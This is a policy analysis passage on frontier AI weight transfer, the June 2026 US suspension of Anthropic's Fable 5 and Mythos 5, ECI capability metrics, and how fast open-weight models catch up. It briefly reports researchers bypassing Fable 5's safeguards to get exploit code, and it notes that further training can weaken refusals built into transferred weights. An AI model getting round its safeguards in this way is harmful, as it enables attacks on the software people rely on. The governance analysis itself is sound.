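# Obsolescence of frontier model weights and the limits of one-time transfer as lasting access

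## What a state receives when it is guaranteed trained weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does. Whoever holds them can copy them like other computer files, so one state can give them to another. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. In talks over an international AI agreement, a state or company that controls a frontier model (the supplier) could promise a copy of the weights to a state that has no such model (the recipient). The recipient would then have a model to fall back on if the supplier later turned unfriendly or pulled ahead.

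Trained weights do not wear out, but developers release better models every few months. The weights are also useless until someone runs them on suitable chips, with enough electricity and staff. The value of the guarantee therefore depends a good deal on what else it includes.

### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and the program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the true continuation more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), puts some of the largest known training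 datasets at more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or about 128 million books. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems and decline certain requests. The numbers stay fixed once the developer stops training.

Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer converts the prompt into numbers, passes them through the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This doesn't alter the weights or require the developer. According to a footnote in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the weights and the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation) together are the whole functioning model. A recipient that has both, and a large enough computer, can run the model offline and get answers of the same quality next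 year as today.

Training is also a large one-time cost, while inference is a small cost that recurs with every use. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate of $78 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At the prices they found in early 2025, a million input tokens and a million output tokens on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $18 in total. A recipient of transferred weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference.

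Most users, including governments, never hold a model's weights. They have hosted access, which means the model stays on the supplier's computers and users send prompts and receive answers through a website or an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls another). Users do not see the weights, architecture or code, and the supplier can change or stop the service at any time.

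### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. The programme gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not sold to the public, so that they could find flaws in software before attackers did. On 2 June the company extended the programme to roughly 150 more organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) said the new organisations were in 15 countries and in industries such as power, healthcare and communications. The Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries.

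A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted Glasswing partners received it.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an instruction to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including access by the company's own foreign employees. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic disputed that this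 was serious, saying that weaker models on the market could do the same. It still complied, and because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for every customer worldwide.

The order applied to all foreign persons but only two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reads the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, as requiring a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of those models to any foreign person anywhere. Harvard Law Review explains that the definition of "foreign" used in the letter covers everyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident, and every entity incorporated outside the US. Allies had no exemption. Anthropic's other models stayed available. On the company's own wording, these should have included Mythos Preview, which it had extended to partner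 countries on 2 June, because the order named Mythos 5. This complicates the common account, given in Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), that partner countries gained Mythos and lost it within two weeks. Even so, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the loss of the newer models as having stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

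The legal basis for blocking a chatbot was doubtful. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the technology itself is not transferred. Mayer Brown calls the new position novel. Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to treat a reply to a prompt as a "release" of the model, but says access to the weights probably is one. A government could therefore block a delivery of weights on firmer legal ground than it had for blocking a chatbot, but a licence rule cannot delete weights that are already on a foreign machine.

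Doubts about the law gave users little protection. The service went down that evening, and the customer who sued did so eleven days later. There was no interagency review beforehand. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told a congressional hearing in July that the law did not require one.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named entities, which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. The government dropped all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its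 wider group of domestic and international partners.

The episode is weak evidence of how long a hostile cut-off would last, because it lasted only eighteen days and was caused by a disputed software bypass rather than a quarrel between states. It is much better evidence of how quickly and widely access can be cut off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, draws the modest conclusion that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government chooses.

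### Four promises on the morning after

Velmark, an invented country of nine million people, has good relations with its AI supplier and no frontier developer of its own. Its tax office drafts letters with the supplier's best model, and its cyber agency uses the same model to search the power grid's software for flaws. If the supplier suddenly cuts off Velmark's access, what Velmark has left the next day depends on which promise it had obtained.

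If Velmark was promised hosted access and that access ends, it keeps the reports the model wrote, the fixes it made, staff who know how to work with such a system, and programs that call a service no longer available. It keeps none of the model itself. It can buy a weaker service elsewhere or use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) compares hosted access with arms exports, noting that a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once delivered, while the provider of a hosted model, and the government behind it, can keep changing what the model does and who may use it.

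A one-time transfer of existing weights is closer to the aircraft. If the cyber agency was already running the model on its own machines, it can continue searching the grid software on Saturday. If Velmark had relied on the hosted version and kept the files in a vault as a reserve, it can't use them until it finds machines to run the model. Either way, the supplier cannot take the copy back. Dennis and colleagues observe that some ways of sharing AI make it practically impossible to restrict or recall a capability later. They count this as a risk, and from a security point of view it is one, but it is also what Velmark wanted. The transfer does not include later models, so in three years Velmark will still have the model it had on Friday.

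A promise of successor models that outperform the one transferred would deal with obsolescence, as long as the supplier keeps it. On Saturday, the supplier has just stopped delivering, and Velmark has only a claim against it and the last model it delivered. With deliveries every six months, that model is at most six months behind the supplier's latest at the cut-off, and it falls further behind afterwards. Promises of this kind have a poor record in related fields. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and Dennis and colleagues note that five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023.

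Whether a state keeps its access to computing power depends on where the chips are. The GovAI paper favours sharing cloud computing because the giver can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needs change. That flexibility also means that Velmark may lose its cloud credits on the same evening as it loses the model. Chips in a data centre on its own soil will stay there and run whatever models Velmark has, whether from transferred weights, an open-weight download or a small model it trained itself. They will not give Velmark a frontier model that it never received.

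So weights and home-based chips together give Velmark a working copy of the model it lost. Neither does so alone.

### Sealed and modifiable weights

The word "weights" in a treaty could still mean two different things. Modifiable weights arrive as unencrypted files. Velmark's engineers can examine them, probe the model for hidden faults (a hard job even with full access), make more copies, and fine-tune the model by training it a little more on Velmark's own language, laws or power grid. Sealed weights arrive encrypted and work only inside hardware that decrypts them internally and outputs the model's answers. Velmark can run the sealed model as often as it likes but cannot read or change it.

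Who holds the key then matters a great deal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every party to an agreement had approved it with a cryptographic signature. That proposal concerns training, but if the same lock were applied to inference, with an approval that expired each month, Velmark's sealed copy would stop working within a month of the cut-off. Velmark would in practice have had only hosted access, even though the copy was in its own building. A copy whose seal needed no renewal would keep working after the cut-off, though Velmark would still depend on the special hardware and could never adapt the model.

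Suppliers have a real reason to prefer the seal, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate. The safeguards made the difference between a product for the general public and one for a few vetted defenders. A good part of those safeguards consisted of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Because classifiers are separate from the weights, a recipient may not be given them, or may leave them switched off. Other safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, which further training can weaken.

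A host can also fix its safeguards remotely. During the June suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique reported by Amazon more than 99% of the time, and every user got it when the service returned. No supplier could do that for weights stored as plain files in Velmark's data centre. Suppliers can therefore be expected to offer sealed weights, and recipients that fear a cut-off to insist on modifiable ones. A guarantee that doesn't specify which kind will be delivered leaves unsettled much of what the two sides would be bargaining over.

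### What existing proposals offer

Dennis and colleagues sort the ways of sharing AI's benefits into three groups: sharing the resources for building AI (computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money that AI earns. Countries can get access to finished systems through applications, APIs or publicly available weights. Applications and APIs are hosted access. Publishing weights gives them to the recipient, but also to everyone else. The paper does not list a confidential transfer of a closed model from one state to another as a form of access. For computing power, it favours shared pools and subsidies, with cloud services as the flexible option.

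The access options carry no duty to supply later models. A subsidised API account would presumably move to newer models as the supplier retired old ones, but only as a matter of commercial habit and only while the account lasted. The GovAI report also warns explicitly that powerful states could use shared benefits to put pressure on the countries that come to rely on them.

Belfield focuses more on institutions and sets out four arrangements: national regulation of frontier training, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an agreement under which only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. In each, a key incentive to take part is access to chips for training and large-scale inference. In the terms used for Velmark, this is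 the promise of computing power. It is partly revocable because members could withhold new chips from a state that broke the rules, but chips already installed would keep running.

The joint project comes nearest to a promise of models. Belfield's closest analogy is the F-35 fighter programme, whose three tiers of partner differ in what they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. Any such project would have to decide how to give its members a finished model. It could host the model at the joint facility and give members direct access, or it could transfer the model to a licensed national entity in each country, which would run it at home. Under hosted access, a member that fell out with the others would be in Velmark's position, with an address that no longer worked. A licensed entity would still have a working model if it had the chips to run it and the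 licence did not come with a lock on the model.

In Belfield's proposal, the project starts with a pilot and grows in stages. Members who keep paying for new training runs would reasonably expect to receive the successor models those runs produce. Their claim would depend on membership and end with it, unlike a supplier's commitment to keep providing models to a non-member.

According to the GovAI paper, AI resources depend on one another, so a large amount of one may be worth little without the rest. A guarantee limited to existing weights is an extreme case, because it gives the recipient one model as it stood on one date, with no claim to a better one and no hardware to run it on.

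## How quickly newer models overtake transferred weights

In three years, Velmark's transferred model will draft tax letters as well as it does today, but other countries will have moved to better models. Some of their tax offices may use those models to handle whole cases instead of only the letters.

People who call old weights obsolete tend to run two claims together. The model's ability at a fixed task does not fall, but its rank does. (The task can change as well, as when parliament rewrites the tax code, but that is a problem of maintenance.)

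A subtraction captures the loss of rank. Let F(t) be the best score of any model in the world at time t, and let w be the score of the transferred model. The frontier gap is

F(t) − w

The transferred weights don't change, so the gap between them and the frontier, F(t), widens exactly as fast as the frontier rises. If the frontier stopped rising, for instance under a negotiated slowdown, the gap would stay constant.

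In practice, F(t) is the best score anyone outside the developer has been able to measure. Developers use models internally before releasing them, and they release some, like Mythos Preview, only to chosen partners. The gap between a recipient and its supplier's best private model is therefore probably larger than the gap in published scores. The frontier gap also compares the recipient with the best model anywhere, rather than the best model it could download for free.

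### How Epoch AI builds its index

Estimating F(t) and w requires a scale that can measure both a model from 2025 and one from 2028. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) does not cover a wide enough range. *Interpreting ECI*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer separate them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, currently 41, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

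The joints are the models that have results on more than one benchmark. Suppose ten models all do worse on benchmark B than on benchmark A. B is then probably the harder test, and a new model that does well on B is probably more capable than an old one that did equally well on A, even if nobody ever gave the two models the same questions. Epoch AI makes all these comparisons at once with a statistical model. For an AI model of capability C and a benchmark of difficulty D, it has the form

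expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and models far above that difficulty all score close to 100%. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* likens the method to item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams.

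The resulting scores have no natural unit and no maximum. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales all other scores relative to those two. A score of 147 is meaningful only in terms of its distance from other scores, such as GPT-5's 150.

Epoch AI refits the whole index with each new batch of results, so an unchanged model's score can shift. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in an edition from late 2025 and 147.1 in a later one. GPT-5 stays at 150 in both because it is one of the index's fixed points. The gap between the two models is therefore 5.8 points in the earlier edition and 2.9 in the later one. Subtracting a score in one edition from a score in another gives a meaningless result.

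Even within one edition, w depends partly on how the recipient runs the model. In the late-2025 table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.0 without extended reasoning and 142.4 when the same weights are allowed up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. A recipient that has to limit reasoning because it is short of chips may therefore start several points below the published score of the model it was promised. More reasoning does not always raise the score. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on medium effort and 148.5 on high in the same table, though a difference of a point or two is weak evidence.

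The ECI has other limits that matter to a state. Some scores come from developers' own reports, and developers may publish only their flattering results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it can do less about developers who tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the research paper behind the method, though Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

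A specialised model can also be excellent at its speciality despite a low general score. Velmark's cyber agency might fine-tune its copy on the grid's control software and find it much more useful than it would expect from the ECI. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security, and the cyber score would be the better guide for that agency.

### Growth of the frontier and turnover at the top

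Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025. A later Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, finds a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. At these rates, a state that received the world's best model would be 14 or 15 points behind after one year and 42 to 45 behind after three. For scale, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

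The third year of such a forecast deserves much less trust than the first. The earlier of the two Epoch analyses found that progress since April 2024 had been about 90% faster than before. A negotiator who based a timetable on the 2023 trend would have expected transferred weights to fall behind about half as fast as they did.

The leading model changes far more often than once a year. In the late-2025 edition, the leaders include Claude 3 Opus (released around the start of March 2024), GPT-4o (May), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), OpenAI's first reasoning models (September and December), o3 (April 2025), the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 (August). That makes at least seven changes in about seventeen months. A count from February 2024 to June 2026 has 17 changes of lead, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Such counts vary with the ranking used and with whether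 two versions of one model count separately.

A change of lead every seven weeks makes very little difference to a recipient each time, even though a treaty might take a year to negotiate. At 14 or 15 points a year, the frontier rises about two points in seven weeks, hardly more than the difference between GPT-5's two effort settings. Velmark's staff would probably not notice the first time another model passed theirs, but they would notice the combined effect of eight or nine such changes.

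In an agreement to transfer weights, "the best model in the world" is a poor description of what the supplier must deliver, because it could refer to one company's model when the diplomats sign and another's when the weights arrive. The second company might not be a party to the agreement. A minimum score, or a maximum gap behind the leading model on the day of delivery, would be easier to check.

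### The o3 weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI has already delivered frontier weights to a government machine. In January 2025, the company agreed with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on the US nuclear arsenal, to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer called Venado. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with its sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

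In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model". That wording allowed the laboratory to receive o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April, before the delivery. An agreement that named only o1 would have entitled the laboratory to a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. The announcement mentioned no schedule for anything after the first installation.

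Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights. Scientists took to the model immediately, and Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told the reporter he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". The laboratory's Venado supercomputer then moved to the classified network, in August according to Vox and "earlier this year" according to the laboratory.

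On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that Venado was running OpenAI's "latest o3 reasoning model". Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) had presented GPT-5 as the company's best system yet. In the late-2025 edition of the ECI, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two points higher than o3, so o3 had been overtaken even before GPT-5 was released.

On the later edition's scores, the gap on the day of the announcement was

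150.0 − 147.1 = 2.9 points

That is about ten weeks of progress at the usual rate. In September 2026 Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, at 167. The gap had become

167 − 147.1 = 19.9 points

Using o3's score from the late-2025 table would give a difference of 22.8 points, but three of those points come from the refit. Epoch AI may have refitted o3 again since, so the difference is best given as "about 20". That agrees with the trend, since o3 was at or near the top when it came out, and 20 points in sixteen and a half months is a little over 14 a year.

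Progress was uneven over that period. The frontier rose about 3 points in the sixteen weeks between o3 and GPT-5, and 17 in the thirteen months after. A recipient that judged the risk of obsolescence by those first sixteen weeks would have underestimated it.

It is not publicly known whether Venado still runs o3. No announcement of a newer model had surfaced by early October 2026, but a weapons laboratory doesn't have to announce one. The Vox article, published in April 2026 after a reporter's visit in January, names only o3. A successor would presumably be carried in by hand, as the first model was in a briefcase, because the laboratory's classified computers are not connected to the internet.

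New machines may provide an occasion to transfer newer weights. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes Mission, a supercomputer with one section, Starlight, intended for running frontier models. Starlight is due in November 2026, and Mission as a whole should enter classified production in March 2028. The newsletter does not name a model for the machine. If the laboratory kept o3 until March 2028 and the frontier kept advancing at its present pace, the gap between them would be around 42 points. The laboratory could avoid that by loading a newer model on Venado, provided OpenAI supplied one.

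Los Alamos is a favourable case because it is in the same country as its supplier, OpenAI, which offered advice from researchers with security clearances. The national laboratories were also already using OpenAI's models for hundreds of other purposes. Even so, OpenAI was selling a newer model before the laboratory announced the old one. Velmark could not expect any of the same advantages from a supplier with which it had quarrelled.

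Venado was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025 and the 22nd-fastest by the time of the Vox article, although it had not become any slower. Similarly, o3 was just as useful to Venado's users after GPT-5 appeared, but they went without the extra help GPT-5 might have given them. That loss is harder to see from inside a closed network.

### Checking the index against the length of tasks

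The ECI depends on benchmark scores, so it helps to compare it with a measure in a more familiar unit, time. METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, estimates how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

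METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, which is 61 times as long, or almost six doublings. Between the same two models, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 24 points, from 125.8 to 150, or about 4 points per doubling of the horizon. Epoch AI found a similar ratio when it launched the ECI, roughly 5 points per doubling.

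The speeds also agree reasonably well. At 5 points per doubling, a frontier that rises 14 or 15 points a year doubles its horizon about every four months. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. METR's January estimate was shorter, at 89 days for the period since 2024, but in March METR corrected an assumption in its method and lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

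For Los Alamos, a gap of 20 points would mean four doublings of the time horizon. GPT-6 Astra should complete half of the tasks that are sixteen times as long as those o3 completes half the time. Nobody can yet check this estimate. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. By the 5-point rule, Astra's horizon would be close to 38 hours, about ten times GPT-5's.

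METR's tasks therefore support the index up to about the spring of 2026. After that, the claim that transferred weights keep falling behind at the same rate depends mainly on benchmarks.

### Whether a point means the same at every level

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a step from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For example, the time horizon doubled with each extra 5 points, so equal steps on the index add more and more hours.

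*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes the objection further, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Somebody who gets six questions right out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than somebody who gets four. On this view, the ECI can rank models, and can perhaps show that progress has sped up by its own measure, but a 20-point gap in 2026 and a 20-point gap in 2030 may be quite different disadvantages.

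The objection is right about the general case, and a recipient can see its practical force from Epoch AI's own formula. Take two invented tasks with the same slope, a = 0.2. Drafting routine tax letters has a difficulty of 130, and finding a certain class of hidden flaw in grid software has a difficulty of 160. The formula then gives these expected scores:

| Task | o3 (147.1) | GPT-6 Astra (167) | Difference in percentage points |
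|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tax letters (difficulty 130) | 97% | over 99.9% | about 3 |
| Hidden software flaws (difficulty 160) | 7% | 80% | about 73 |

The frontier gap is 19.9 points in both rows. This is a small nuisance for the tax office, but it leaves the cyber agency with a model that nearly always fails at something a foreign agency's model can usually do. The gap measures how far the recipient has fallen behind, but how much that matters depends on which tasks the recipient needs the model to do.

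A single score can also obscure differences between a model's skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch's method to four separate skills because benchmark results vary in more than one dimension. Some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which makes it awkward to rank tests on a single scale of difficulty. Two models with the same general score may therefore suit different work, and a transferred model that was unusually strong at Velmark's main task might stay competitive at it for longer than its general score implies. Velmark could check this by running each new model it can access on a private set of its own problems, which would be a better guide to the value of its weights than any published index.

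### Progress on real research work

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark. Much research can't be marked this way, because someone has to choose a question, notice that an experiment went wrong and judge whether the answer is worth anything. If AI models improve more slowly at such work, old weights will fall less far behind at it than the ECI suggests.

Some evidence from 2026 supports this. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat over a period when the ECI kept rising on trend. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6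 Sol, an OpenAI model, had much the same outcome.

Two case studies cannot establish a rate of progress, and Naam's conclusion is one analyst's reading of one company's results. Anthropic reports very different results from its own laboratory. It says that Claude, under human supervision, "led" under 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Those ratings also call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them, but a rise of that size would be hard to explain if there had been no progress at all.

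Models have probably improved quickly at the parts of research that resemble engineering and more slowly at those that require judgement. If a recipient wanted weights for its scientists, the engineering help would probably look dated within a year or two. An old model might stay closer to the frontier on questions of judgement, mainly because the newest models are not yet very good at them either.

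## What freely downloadable models leave a guarantee to add

Velmark can download the weights of Kimi K2.6, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for free and without a treaty. Open-weight models have mostly trailed the best closed models by months. A guarantee of closed weights adds whatever those weights can do that the free ones available at the same date can't.

### Exclusive value

Let w again be the transferred model's ECI score, and let O(t) be the score of the best open-weight model at time t. The exclusive value of the transfer is

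A(t) = max(0, w − O(t))

It never falls below zero, because Velmark can switch to the open model as soon as that model is better.

Suppose open-weight models reach each level of capability L months after the closed frontier does. L is the open-weight lag, and O(t) = F(t − L). If the transferred model was the best in the world when it came out, at time 0, then w = F(0) and

A(t) = max(0, F(0) − F(t − L))

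The two terms are equal when t = L, so the exclusive value runs out one lag after the model's release, however fast the frontier is rising. The growth rate affects only the size of the advantage until then. If the frontier gains g points a month,

A(t) = g(L − t) until t = L, and zero afterwards

If freely downloadable models lag the frontier by 4 months and scores rise by 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, a model delivered on its release day starts 1.25 × 4 = 5 points ahead of the free alternative. By the rough rule of 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, it can handle tasks about twice as long. Its lead shrinks by 1.25 points a month and is gone after four months.

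Velmark gets no benefit before the weights arrive. If delivery comes d months after release, the lead starts at g(L − d) points and falls to zero over the next L − d months. With a two-month delay, the lead starts at 2.5 points and lasts two months. The delay makes the lead both smaller and shorter, so it cuts the total advantage by three quarters, from 10 point-months to 2.5. Los Alamos announced that it was running o3 more than four months after OpenAI had released the model, and by then the exclusive value under this formula is zero.

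A supplier could also deliver a model before its public release, or one that it never intends to sell. Delivery two months before release would extend the window from four months to six. This is probably the least demanding improvement a recipient could ask for, although the supplier would be handing over its newest model when it is most valuable.

### How long the lag is

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of about three months since January 2023 (3.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The gap sometimes closed altogether. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

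Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI updated the estimate in May 2026, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model had not been significantly better. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. The average lag was four months. It is unclear whether open models had lost ground since the earlier estimate, because its interval included four months and the two methods differed slightly.

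Counting an open model as level when it wins only 5% of the time is generous to the open model. When Edwards and Emberson required its score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. They also measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points of growth a year, a six-month lag amounts to 7.5 points and a four-month lag to only 5. A recipient that cares about every point should expect a lead of nearer 8 points, lasting about six months. The 5-point figure suits a recipient that cares only about differences it can reliably detect.

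Real releases are lumpier than either figure implies. Suppose Velmark had received GPT-5's weights on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, which put GPT-5 at 150, give roughly this history:

| Date | Best open-weight model | Its score | Exclusive value of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | 145.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 3.5 |
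| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 0.1 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 0 |

The lead started close to the 5 points in the formula but took eight months to disappear, because open models gained less than a point between August and December. Velmark probably would not have noticed the last few months of it, because Kimi K2.5's score in January was well within Epoch AI's error range for GPT-5 (146.4 to 157.6).

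Velmark's cyber agency would care more about a lag measured on its own kind of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a measurement in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 4 to 7 months behind. The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or taking a program apart to see how it works, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers this the weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated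 networks than narrow tasks.

In AISI's internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025, the lag on cyber work had been 6 to 10 months, so it seems to have narrowed. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities and says the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. In October, Lee and Barry put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the open leader. The tests differ, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap widened again.

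All of these estimates measure how long an open model took to match an older closed model. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with both scoring about 51. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and nobody could calculate in June how long an open model would take to reach that score. A state receiving new weights needs to know how long it will be before an open model matches them. If the transferred model is a large advance over earlier models, this may take longer than the past average.

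### Whether equal scores mean equal models

If open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more than their closed rivals do, the open models will look closer to the frontier than they are.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, tested for this by separating nine public benchmarks from eight whose questions are private. For each benchmark, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each of a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. The writers suspect the lag on real work is even longer, because the big closed labs have more business customers and more feedback from them, but they call this speculation.

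A lag of 8 to 10 months would make the guarantee considerably more valuable. At 15 points a year, the lead on release day would be 10 to 12.5 points, and Velmark would still have at least six months of exclusive use if delivery were two months late.

The private figure also has problems. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions from Chinese developers, and those companies sometimes run the models slightly badly. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which may have raised closed models' scores on it. Some benchmarks had not tested every major model, and the analysis relied largely on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether a missing model would have changed a result. The difference between public and private tests is large enough that some of it is probably real, but this evidence is too weak to put the true lag at ten months.

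The open models of summer 2026 have also done well at work that is hard to fake. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, for anything economically valuable. But they describe GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A recipient that needed this level of ability could have downloaded a model that had it for free.

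### Why open models catch up

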